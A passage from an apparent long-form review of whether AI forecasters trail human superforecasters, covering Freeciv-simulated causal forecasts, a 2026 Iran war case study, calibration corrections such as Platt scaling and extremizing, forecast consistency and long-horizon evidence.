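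Without a write-up, we can't know which models FRI tested, on how many questions, or how well people did on the same questions. The human scores matter most, because a drop in AI scores on conditional questions explains the gap with superforecasters only if superforecasters' scores drop less. Liptay and colleagues also describe conditional questions as significantly harder, and people may find them harder too.

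The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions in late 2026. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person, and they expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. FRI is preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

### How ForecastBench-Sim creates a second history

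Researchers can check forecasts about what would have happened otherwise in a simulation, because they can rerun it with a different action. IARPA, which funded the original forecasting tournaments, did this with people in its FOCUS program. The program aimed to help analysts judge how history would have gone if someone had acted differently on a certain date. Hundreds of people made such forecasts about complex simulations.

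Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), all at FRI, apply the idea to AI in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They simulate a world with Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which rival peoples found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. Computer players control every side.

The benchmark saves each game at turn 60 and converts its state into a report of about 300 lines and six maps. The report lists each civilization's government, treasury, cities, technologies and armed forces, along with their history since the first turn. The forecaster reads this report and answers questions about seven later points in the game, from turn 90 to turn 270. In one game, the Komi civilization has 19 cities at turn 60, and one question is whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240. The forecaster can't see the later turns, but the computer has already played them, so researchers can score the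 forecasts immediately.

To test causal forecasts, the program copies the saved game, changes one thing and lets the computer play on. This creates two worlds that were identical until turn 60. In the pilot tests, the change either made a civilization a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. A model answers each question twice, once from the original report and once after being told about the change. Lee and colleagues score both forecasts against what happened in the changed world. The gain is how much this information improved the model's score.

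Another advantage of a game, according to Alexander, is that researchers can replay it as often as they like and see the full range of outcomes. The June 2026 version scores each forecast against only one continuation of the game, and Lee and colleagues list repeated replays as future work.

Replays would make causal questions much easier to answer. Suppose the Komi would pass 25 cities in 50% of games without a change of government, and in 62% of games if they became a republic. With one game of each kind, and independent luck in each, the two games would have the same result half the time. In 19% of cases, the Komi would pass 25 cities only in the game where they did not become a republic, so the change would appear to have backfired. A thousand replays of each kind would show the 12-percentage-point effect clearly.

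### What the simulated worlds have shown

Information about the change improved the forecasts of all nine models in the main comparison. Average improvements in Brier score ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the switch to a republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the extra gold. These models could evidently make some use of a hypothetical change.

But the gains don't require much causal understanding. If a question asks whether a treasury will exceed some amount, adding 500 to the forecast may be enough. A model could also gain just by becoming less confident. On the ordinary questions, the nine models' Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Any wording that pushed the weaker models' forecasts toward 50% would have helped them.

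Lee and colleagues tested how wording affected another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier score was 0.169 with the original prompt and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, so the word "if" did not affect its forecasts much. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. The researchers conclude that the model was responding to the content of the change, which seems right. A score of 0.360 is much worse than always answering 50%, but the paper does not make clear which world's outcomes it used for this test, so the result shows that the model reacted strongly but not whether it reacted well. A sensible reaction would produce a worse score against the original world's outcomes, while a score this bad against the changed world's outcomes would mean the model reacted badly.

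The pilots also lack two comparisons needed to test the causal explanation. The first is between conditional and causal forecasts. Lee and colleagues plan to measure conditional forecasts by collecting many games and recording which events tend to occur together, but they have not released that part. The second is with skilled people. No superforecaster has taken the test, and the ten participants who tried 24 ordinary questions did no better, as a group, than assigning equal probability to each possible answer.

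### From a game to the real world

Models that do well on ForecastBench-Sim also tend to do well on real events. Across 30 models, the correlation between their ranking on the game's yes-or-no questions and their ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.63 on questions about the nearest point in the game. But the game ranking also had a correlation of 0.48 with a general index of AI capability, so stronger models may just do better at both. None of these correlations covers the questions about changed worlds.

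There is better evidence that at least one kind of error carries over from games to real events. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that stronger models made worse forecasts of extreme outcomes in the strategy game Freeciv, and found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and inflation.

Alexander argues that the game can be informative even though the real world is harder to forecast, because the accuracy a model loses when it moves from ordinary to conditional to causal questions might be similar in both settings. But the loss might be larger in the real world. Freeciv has fixed rules, which its players have explained in guides that a language model may have read, while there are no such rules for how a coup affects inflation. Freeciv's computer players also follow set routines, as Lee and colleagues note, while real governments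 adapt to what their rivals do. A model that does badly in the game would probably do badly in the real world too, but doing well in the game is weaker evidence that it would do well outside it.

### Forecasts during the 2026 war with Iran

During a real crisis, researchers can read a model's reasoning about causes before anyone knows the outcome, though they can't observe how events would have gone otherwise. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* for the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6 and wrote 42 questions. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received news articles from before each moment, reasoned about the situation and gave a probability.

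The score is 1 minus the average distance between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.50 and perfect foresight would score 1. The table gives the average for the five models.

| Date | Event | Examples of what the models had to forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 27 | Operation Epic Fury | US strikes on Iran; sanctions or diplomacy instead | 0.71 |
| Feb 28 | Israeli-US strikes | Iranian retaliation and its targets | 0.80 |
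| Feb 28 | Iranian strikes | Disruption of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 0.71 |
| Mar 1 | Missiles toward British bases on Cyprus | Entry of the UK or NATO into the war | 0.73 |
| Mar 1 | Attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker | Naval escorts; swings in oil prices | 0.73 |
| Mar 2 | Qatar halts energy production | Gas shortages and price rises | 0.85 |
| Mar 2 | Damage to the Natanz nuclear site | Iran's withdrawal from nuclear commitments | 0.68 |
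| Mar 3 | US begins evacuating its citizens | Deployment of US ground forces | 0.73 |
| Mar 3 | Nine countries involved; Israeli ground invasion | Further countries joining; more ground operations | 0.55 |
| Mar 3 | Mojtaba Khamenei becomes Supreme Leader | Escalation or negotiation; unrest in Iran | 0.76 |
| Mar 6 | Iran apologizes to its neighbors | Ceasefire talks; fewer attacks on Gulf states | 0.61 |

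The models often did trace how one event would lead to another. Before the first strikes, Claude argued that the US had sent so many forces to the region that withdrawing them without a deal would be politically damaging. After the attack on the tanker, it pointed out that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships, even if Iran never blocked it. When Qatar stopped production, GPT-5.4 reasoned that Asian and European buyers would bid against each other for the remaining gas and that poorer countries would run short first.

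The models had more trouble judging what political leaders would do. On February 27, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash recognized that strikes might be imminent, but when they considered diplomacy as a separate question, they gave it more weight than was consistent with that view. Gemini also thought Britain was fairly likely to enter the war, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it, although the British government had declined to join the first strikes. After the attack on Natanz, Gemini reasoned that a government fighting for survival would have little reason to keep its nuclear commitments. Claude noted that formally leaving them would have serious disadvantages of its own.

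The lowest score came on March 3, when nine countries were already involved. All five models expected the war to spread further. Claude had the worst score of the five that day, 0.35, even though it explained in detail how defense pacts could draw in more countries. A plausible explanation like this can make an outcome seem more likely than it is.

Li and colleagues conclude that models reason more reliably about economics and logistics than about ambiguous politics. The economic questions had the highest average score, 0.79, compared with 0.67 for both the questions about the war's spread and those about political signals. But the economic questions may have been easier. One asked whether attacks on oil tankers could lead to significant volatility in oil prices, and few people would have answered No.

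The scoring method is also unreliable because it is not proper, so it rewards overconfidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold forecasts can inflate the score and that some events they counted as not having happened might have occurred later. They give the figures less weight than their reading of the models' answers.

Later news may also have leaked to the model. One of Claude's answers from February 28 discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Supreme Leader, which the study's own timeline puts on March 3, though the quotation may instead belong to a later stage. No people answered the questions, so the study can't show whether superforecasters would have judged the politics better.

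### Causal diagrams as forecasting aids

If weak causal reasoning is the main problem, forecasters might improve by writing down the causes before choosing a probability. A formal way to do this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events or conditions, and each has a table giving its probability for every state of those that point to it. The network for the election example has two arrows from the present economy, one to the election result and one to next year's economy. If the arrows represent causes, a computer can turn a conditional forecast into a causal one by deleting every arrow that points to the event someone is going to bring about.

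Few studies have tested whether such diagrams improve forecasts of world events. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used nearly 700,000 human forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Its networks estimated which forecasts deserved trust, based on the forecaster's past accuracy, the distance from the crowd's view, the time left and the forecast itself. They did not represent the causes of wars or elections. Even at estimating trust, the networks did worse than a weighted average of the crowd with a simple statistical correction, though they did better than a standard regression.

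In the IARPA-funded research program, teams of three had to draw a causal model of a simulated game before making a forecast, naming at least five factors and the direction and size of their effects. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes this process but compares only ways of combining the forecasts. All the teams drew a model, so the results can't show whether doing so improved the forecasts.

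In the closest thing to a test with AI, Chi and colleagues' system did worse when it drew diagrams of causes and effects than when it only searched for news. Better causal reasoning might still help, since a poor diagram may be worse than none, but nobody has yet shown that this kind of aid improves accuracy.

### How much of the gap could this explain?

A skeptic can reply that most forecasting questions require little causal reasoning. A forecaster can judge whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month from how often such records are broken. ForecastBench's dataset questions are even easier to answer this way because, as Bastani and colleagues explain, the prompt includes the current value of the quantity being forecast. Many other questions are about whether something will change by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. On these questions, a forecaster who starts from the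 status quo and adjusts a little for the time remaining will be hard to beat.

The study that included the Brazilian bill gives a rough measure of how often causal mistakes matter. Liptay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast 1,417 questions, mostly about politics, policy and economics in late 2025. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of its worst forecasts, chosen because they were far from the outcome or much worse than those of a stronger AI system the researchers had built. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in only 24. They considered most of the others good, which suggests that those forecasts did badly because of bad luck or missing information.

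The most serious errors were about what leaders wanted and whether they would do what they said. In October 2025, Nigeria's main union of university teachers was on a two-week warning strike, and its president said of the next stage that there would be "no going back". Opus gave a 72% chance of another national strike by the end of the year. It had read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning and treated a bargaining threat as a commitment. The stronger system gave 30%, citing progress in the talks and the union's usual practice of giving the government some weeks after suspending a strike. The union signed an agreement in December without striking again.

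Twenty-four errors in 1,417 forecasts may sound negligible, but large errors are expensive. On the strike, the stronger system's Brier score was better by 0.43. On the Brazilian bill, where it gave 70% after identifying the summit as a reason to act, it was better by 0.40. If all 24 errors cost about as much as these two, correcting them would improve Opus's average by

24 × 0.41 / 1,417 ≈ 0.007.

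That is only about 5% of its total Brier score of 0.131. However, the stronger system led Opus by just 0.011, so a few failures of this kind could account for much of the difference between a good forecaster and an excellent one.

The estimate is probably too high for these 24 cases. The researchers picked them from forecasts that had turned out badly, and the same habits must sometimes have helped. A forecaster who expects stalled bills to stay stalled will usually be right. Some of the 24 errors were also not errors of causal reasoning, such as replacing a sound forecast with a more cautious one. On the other hand, nobody reviewed the forecasts that scored well, some of which may have been right for the wrong reasons. The study also compares one AI system with another, so it shows where Opus could improve but not whether superforecasters would have avoided the same mistakes.

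The skeptic's best evidence comes from the 2026 results. By the fall, the leading AI systems were about level with superforecasters on ordinary questions, but the experts Alexander consulted believed AI still trailed superforecasters on conditional ones. If both judgments are correct, a system can match superforecasters on the usual tests without reasoning as well as they do about how events affect one another. Weak causal reasoning would then explain little of the gap those tests used to measure, though it could still matter a lot to someone deciding what to do.

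## The explanation from poor calibration

The third main explanation of the gap is that models often have the evidence and reasoning they need to forecast well but still give the wrong probability. Some give 95% when 75% would be right, and others stay close to 50% when the evidence is strong. A model may also give probabilities that contradict each other, or change a forecast too much or too little in response to news.

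If this explanation were correct, the gap should have been easy to close, because a formula based on past results can correct a forecaster like Ben, whose 90% forecasts came true only 60% of the time. Such a formula can't help a forecaster like Anna, who gave every event the same probability.

### How large the errors are

Studies usually measure calibration by the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) measured this gap for five leading models on questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. All five were overconfident, with average gaps of 12 to 40 percentage points, and extended reasoning made calibration worse. Models that answered a similar share of questions correctly differed as much as threefold in calibration.

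*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) had reported much better results two months earlier. The table compares the two studies with Claude Opus's result on Polymarket questions that resolved after its training data ended.

| Study | Forecaster | Calibration gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nel | Five leading models | 12 to 40 |
| Yang and colleagues | Stronger models | 5 or less |
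| Yang and colleagues | Weaker models | 6 to 20 |
| Yang and colleagues | Market price | 6.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus, without search | about 11 |

The figure for Claude is the square root of the calibration error in its Brier score, so it gives more weight to large gaps than a plain average would.

The first two studies both tested leading models of 2025, so their results probably differ because of the questions and how the researchers asked them. Differences between models matter too. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four AI agents made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration. None of them beat the betting market. These figures don't cover the specialized systems that matched top human forecasters in 2026.

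Calibration also varies with the predicted probability. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between stronger and weaker models was widest for forecasts below 10% or above 90%. OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it was that confident.

Combining several models may not remove these errors, because similar models tend to make the same ones. The squared errors of pairs of Claude models had an average correlation of 0.53 on Polymarket questions from before 2025 and 0.75 on questions from after June 2025. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' forecasts move toward the same base rates when the models have no information about the outcome.

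### Platt scaling and extremizing

The usual corrections work with odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Platt scaling multiplies this logarithm by a constant a and adds a constant b:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

The original forecast is p and the corrected one is p′. Researchers choose the a and b that would have given the best scores on past questions. If a system hedges, a will be above 1, which moves forecasts away from 50%, and if it is overconfident, a will be below 1, which moves them toward 50%. The constant b shifts every forecast toward Yes or toward No, which can correct a general bias toward one answer.

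Extremizing combines several forecasts of the same event. It averages their log odds and multiplies the average by a constant d, usually above 1:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = d · (1/n) · Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

As *AIA Forecaster* notes, this is the same as averaging the log odds and then applying Platt scaling with a = d and b = 0.

Suppose three runs of a model give an event a 60%, 70% and 80% chance. Their log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, which average 0.88, or 71%. Multiplying 0.88 by √3, a value Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022, gives 1.52, or 82%. If events like this one happen 82% of the time, this correction improves the expected Brier score by (0.82 − 0.71)², or about 0.012. If they happen 71% of the time, it worsens the score by the same amount.

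Bridgewater's researchers tested a multiplier of √3 on the ForecastBench questions from July 2024. It improved the Brier score of an average of ten AI forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 60% and 80% or between 20% and 40%. The correction hardly changes forecasts near 50%, and it can only slightly improve the scores of those near 0% or 100%.

The superforecasters' median was also too cautious, though less so than the AI system. A multiplier of 1.72 would have improved the median most, compared with 2.27 for the AI system.

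### Why a correction can fail on new questions

A correction describes how a forecaster's past probabilities related to outcomes, and that relationship can change. When Bridgewater's researchers fitted the constants to the questions from Halawi and colleagues' study, the correction improved the score on the ForecastBench questions to only 0.1104. That was a little over half the gain from using √3.

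Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, later applied the multiplier of √3 to forecasts by a newer model, GPT-5.1 with web search, on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The multiplier made the Brier score 1.7% worse. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than the older system, in which case moving its forecasts further from 50% makes them overconfident.

A change in the questions can cause the same problem. A correction learned on a set of questions where 40% resolve Yes may give probabilities that are too high on a set where only 20% do. ForecastBench draws on nine sources, so *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tried a version of the correction with one multiplier for all of them and a separate shift for each.

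Even a test on held-out data can make a correction look more effective than it is. Murphy corrected each forecast with a formula fitted to all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question made on other dates. Murphy warns that the results may be optimistic and don't establish how well the correction would work on unseen questions.

### Stronger models and explosive growth

A yes-or-no question tests a forecast at a single threshold, which can hide serious errors about extreme outcomes. Merrill and colleagues instead asked 29 models for five points on a range of possible values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A model's 90th percentile is the value it thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers scored the whole range with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

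CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be no higher than z. The second term is 1 if z is at least as high as the actual outcome y, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and a lower score is better.

The table shows how forecast accuracy correlated with models' general ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. A positive correlation means stronger models forecast better.

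| Data | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv game, nearest point | +0.67 |
| Freeciv game, farthest point | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Artificial steady growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| 12 periods of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
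| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Modern US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention slowed them. They gave the models 60 days of rising numbers, without a label, and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. Stronger models did worse than weaker ones on these epidemics, but better on series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The problem therefore occurs only when growth accelerates and then suddenly ends.

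The proposed mechanism is that stronger models recognize exponential growth better and then extend it too far. This raises their 90th percentile a great deal but hardly changes their 10th. Suppose a weak model's 90th percentile for the number of cases in an outbreak is 2,000, a strong model's is 50,000, and the outbreak reaches 1,200. When the outcome is below the 90th percentile, the standard penalty is one-tenth of the difference, so the weak model loses 80 points and the strong one 4,880. Yet the strong model may well have done better at forecasting whether cases would pass 1,000, because it assigned more probability to high numbers.

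The same reversal appeared in the game data. When the researchers converted the models' ranges into yes-or-no forecasts, the correlation on the four quantities most prone to decline changed from −0.51 to +0.50. Benchmarks that use only yes-or-no questions can miss this failure.

This pattern differs from ordinary overconfidence because stronger models gave wider ranges. In the measles data, only 21% of outcomes 16 weeks ahead fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. Most forecasts were therefore too low, and the stronger models, which set higher percentiles, came closer to 90%. They still scored worse, probably because a few of their forecasts were far too high. Several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had average CRPS values above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best models.

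The pattern also appears in real-world data as well as simulations. However, the researchers chose the COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation data because growth had already reversed in them, so these cases can't show how often a forecaster would encounter the problem. The measles data are a fairer test because they include every usable state and season from 1928 to 1962.

Second, the models usually received only unlabeled numbers, while a real forecaster knows what the numbers measure. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 result from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, telling the models in a sentence that the data tracked a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

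Naming the subject did not improve forecasts of hyperinflation, although models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about these periods. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

A further test on Meta's Llama 3.1 suggests that larger models won't necessarily fix this. Both greater size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant increased errors on artificial epidemics. At the longest forecast horizon, that training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

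No humans forecast these series, so the study can't show whether superforecasters would have done better. The effect also disappears in yes-or-no scores, so it can't explain the gap on ForecastBench. The effect matters more for a hospital or a bank that has to prepare for extreme outcomes.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Probabilities for related events must be consistent. The chances that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%. The same is true of any set of outcomes if exactly one of them must occur. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, because anything that happens by June has also happened by December. Researchers can check whether forecasts follow these rules without waiting for the outcomes.

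GPT-5.1 broke them often when Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked it each question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed 100% by about 22 percentage points. For longer lists of outcomes, the typical error was about 47 points. (Both figures are the square root of the average squared error.)

A contradiction between two forecasts proves that at least one is wrong but doesn't show which. Suppose a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing by June and a 40% chance of passing by December. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% by June and 50% by December, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 30% and 40%, it improves the June forecast but makes the December forecast, which was already right, less accurate.

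Yuan, Alur and colleagues therefore used the reasoning behind each forecast to decide what to change. For every question, one model wrote roughly six related questions, and GPT-5.1 forecast them all. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and their reasoning, and revised each probability. They had trained this smaller model on resolved questions to be accurate, avoid contradictions and stay close to the original forecasts.

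On 1,587 new questions, this improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375, and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. The table compares the full method with versions that leave out one part and with simpler alternatives. The last column shows how much each reduced the error in probabilities that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
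|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No training penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| No related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that removes contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The gain in accuracy seems to have come mainly from a second model, trained on past outcomes to evaluate GPT-5.1's arguments. Removing the written reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The gain did not come from enforcing consistency, since training without the penalty for contradictions gave an equally good Brier score, and so did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the original one. The full method's lead in accuracy over a simple average of ten forecasts could also be chance (p = 0.21).

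Consistency is still useful in itself, because a planner can't act sensibly on forecasts that give three rival candidates a combined 147% chance of winning.

### Revising a forecast when news arrives

Good forecasters change their probabilities as news comes in, and the size of each change is a further test of calibration. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a benchmark for measuring this with 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and related news items. A model forecasts once without the news and once with it, and the researchers compare the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. They use the crowd instead of the final outcome because a sensible revision can still turn out to be wrong.

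The study concludes that models often revise in the right direction but by far too little, though its results on direction are worse than this suggests. The models' revisions matched the crowd's in direction (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases, roughly what random guessing among three options would achieve. When asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Giving the two larger models all the news since the question opened, instead of one item, made their revisions match the crowd's less often.

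The test may exaggerate the problem. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so their smallest possible revision was about 10 percentage points, while a crowd forecast can move by one point. A model that correctly judged the news to be minor and kept its answer got no credit if the crowd had moved at all. All the models were also very small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

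Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that EvolveCast does not directly compare the size of the models' revisions with that of the crowd's. Jhang tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday inferences. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. All 15 model setups revised in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points.

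In 13 of the 15 setups, the models revised by 2 to 9 points less when the new fact began with "Someone said that". Giving less weight to hearsay is reasonable, but in several setups this wording also made the models move in the wrong direction more often. The data do not include a correct size for each revision, so the study can't show whether the models revised too much or too little.

Evidence from real events is mixed. In Li and colleagues' study of the war with Iran, the models first expected rapid containment and moved toward predicting a longer conflict as news arrived. But in the stock-index example from Karkar and Chopra's study, a model raised its forecast too far after reading optimistic news. Models may revise their forecasts by the wrong amount without consistently revising too little.

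### How much of the gap recalibration could remove

Recalibration can remove calibration error but can't improve discrimination, because Platt scaling with a positive multiplier keeps forecasts in the same order. This limits what it can do against a good benchmark. If a market's prices are already well calibrated, a forecaster's advantage over it is, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show,

(forecaster's discrimination − market's discrimination) − forecaster's calibration error.

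Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster needs better discrimination to beat such a market. In Yang and colleagues' study, the leading models were better calibrated than the market but had similar Brier scores. This suggests the models were slightly worse at discrimination.

Recalibration could greatly improve a badly calibrated model's forecasts. An average calibration gap of 12 percentage points adds at least 0.014 to a Brier score, and a gap of 40 points adds at least 0.16. Four of the five models that Nel tested did no better than always forecasting the base rate. Perfect recalibration would have brought all of them to at least that level, but superforecasters do much better.

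For better models, two earlier results give a rough upper limit on how much of the gap poor calibration explains. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.020. The calibration error of Claude Opus on Polymarket questions was 0.012, or 60% of that gap. This limit is generous because it assumes a perfect correction for the AI and none for the superforecasters. It is also uncertain because it combines results from different models and questions, and because the 95% interval for Claude's calibration error runs from 0.007 to 0.021.

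Corrections that researchers have tried gained less. Bridgewater's best-known correction, the multiplier of √3, gained 0.0064, about a third of the same gap. The version fitted to another set of questions gained 0.0036, less than a fifth of it.

Published comparisons that suggest a much larger gap are hard to interpret. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports a Brier score of 0.0225 for Metaculus's expert forecasters and 0.1352 for o3. But the experts' score is a median, and their mean was 0.1573, so the comparison probably overstates their lead.

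With perfect recalibration, Claude Opus would have scored 0.181 on the Polymarket questions instead of 0.193. A forecaster that always gave the base rate would have scored 0.215. To improve much beyond 0.181, the model would have needed better information or better reasoning about each event.

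## Whether AI systems fall further behind as the horizon lengthens

Almost all the evidence that AI matches human superforecasters comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months, so people who accept the near ties of 2026 can still disagree about questions that take years. If AI's main advantage is reading recent news quickly, that advantage should fade for events a decade away, since little of today's news bears on them. But if long-range forecasting depends mostly on base rates, AI should keep up with superforecasters, because it already handles base rates well.

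### How far ahead the comparisons look

The Spring 2026 Metaculus match covered January to April, and the sample questions in *FutureEval spring results* are about figures for a single month. The match's forecast horizons were therefore at most about four months.

ForecastBench asks each dataset question at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, according to its founding paper. The table shows when the superforecasters' forecasts from July 21, 2024 resolve. It also shows these dates for Cassi's best system, which Dominus lists as "Cassi-2026-05-10", assuming that this label gives the date of the system's first forecasts.

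| Horizon | Superforecasters | Cassi's best system |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 2024 | May 2026 |
| 30 days | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| 90 days | October 2024 | August 2026 |
| 180 days | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| 1 year | July 2025 | May 2027 |
| 3 years | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 5 years | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10 years | July 2034 | May 2036 |

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity in July 2026, only the system's 7-day and 30-day forecasts on dataset questions had reached their resolution dates. As of early December, neither side's three-, five- or ten-year forecasts had reached theirs.

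Market questions have no fixed horizon, because each stays open until the platform settles it. Of the superforecasters' 90 market questions, 33 were still open after two years, in August 2026, so the results leave out many of the longest-running questions.

The questions that resolve early are also a biased sample. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether an event will happen within five years, and each event has a 20% chance. After two years, about eight of the events will have happened. Those eight questions resolve Yes, while the rest stay open because their events could still happen. On the eight, a forecaster who correctly gave every event a 20% chance has a Brier score of 0.64, while one who gave every event 90% has a better score of 0.01.

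ForecastBench's original design reduced this bias by also scoring prediction-market questions that had not yet resolved, using the crowd's latest forecast in place of the outcome. If a system gives a 10% chance of a Mars landing by 2030 and the crowd gives 3%, the system's provisional score is (0.10 − 0.03)², or about 0.005. But this method rewards agreement with the crowd, so it can't show whether a system forecasts distant events better than the crowd.

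### Accuracy by time before the event

The most direct evidence on horizon comes from Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues describe in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. It takes events from the prediction market Kalshi and asks models to forecast each one several times, waiting until half the remaining time has passed before asking again. For an event 16 days away, the models would answer 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before it. Every model gets the same news reports and the current market prices.

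Both the models and the market became more accurate as events approached. Several leading models beat the market far in advance, but the market was more accurate in the final hours. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining background knowledge when there is little news, while traders react faster to news as it breaks. The main results exclude forecasts from the last three hours, because accuracy then depends mostly on who has the latest information.

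The models did worst relative to the market when the event was closest, the opposite of what we would expect if AI fell further behind at longer horizons. This fits the explanation that the models' information is incomplete or out of date, since old news hurts a forecast most when the outcome is being decided.

However, "far in advance" means a fairly short time in this study. About 76% of the 1,367 events were in sports. GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models the paper highlights, could forecast at most about ten weeks ahead, because OpenAI released it in August 2025 and the study counted only events that resolved before October 11.

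The comparison also depends on how accurate the market is at each horizon. A trader who corrects a mispriced contract a year early has to tie up money until it pays out, so small errors may not be worth correcting. Suppose that a month before a set of events, the market has a Brier score of 0.20, an AI system 0.19 and a superforecaster 0.17. A day before the events, the market and the superforecaster both score 0.10 and the AI scores 0.12. The AI beats the market at a month and loses to it at a day, but it trails the superforecaster by 0.02 both times. Prophet Arena had no human forecasters apart from the traders, so its results could reflect a change in the market's accuracy rather than in the gap between AI systems and superforecasters.

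It is not clear that a shortage of money makes early prices worse. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, found no general tendency for heavily traded markets to be more accurate. Decker also found that when traders won a bet by luck and put the winnings into other markets, the extra money did not change those markets' accuracy in the short run. But Decker did not compare markets by horizon, and thinks larger markets may still attract better forecasters over time.

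The models' advantage was small in any case. Over all the horizons in the main results, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 could also see the market price, so it only had to improve on that price slightly to beat the market. Someone who bet a dollar on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts would have got back about 94 cents on average.

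### How well people forecast years ahead

AI can fall behind people at long range only if people have some skill at that range, and few studies have tested whether they do. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined historical forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that Metaculus had few resolved questions with horizons beyond five years.

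The best test of human long-range forecasting began in 1988, when Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, Tetlock asked 34 people similar questions, and also whether certain borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

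The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three horizons. The third row is for a forecaster who always gave the average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
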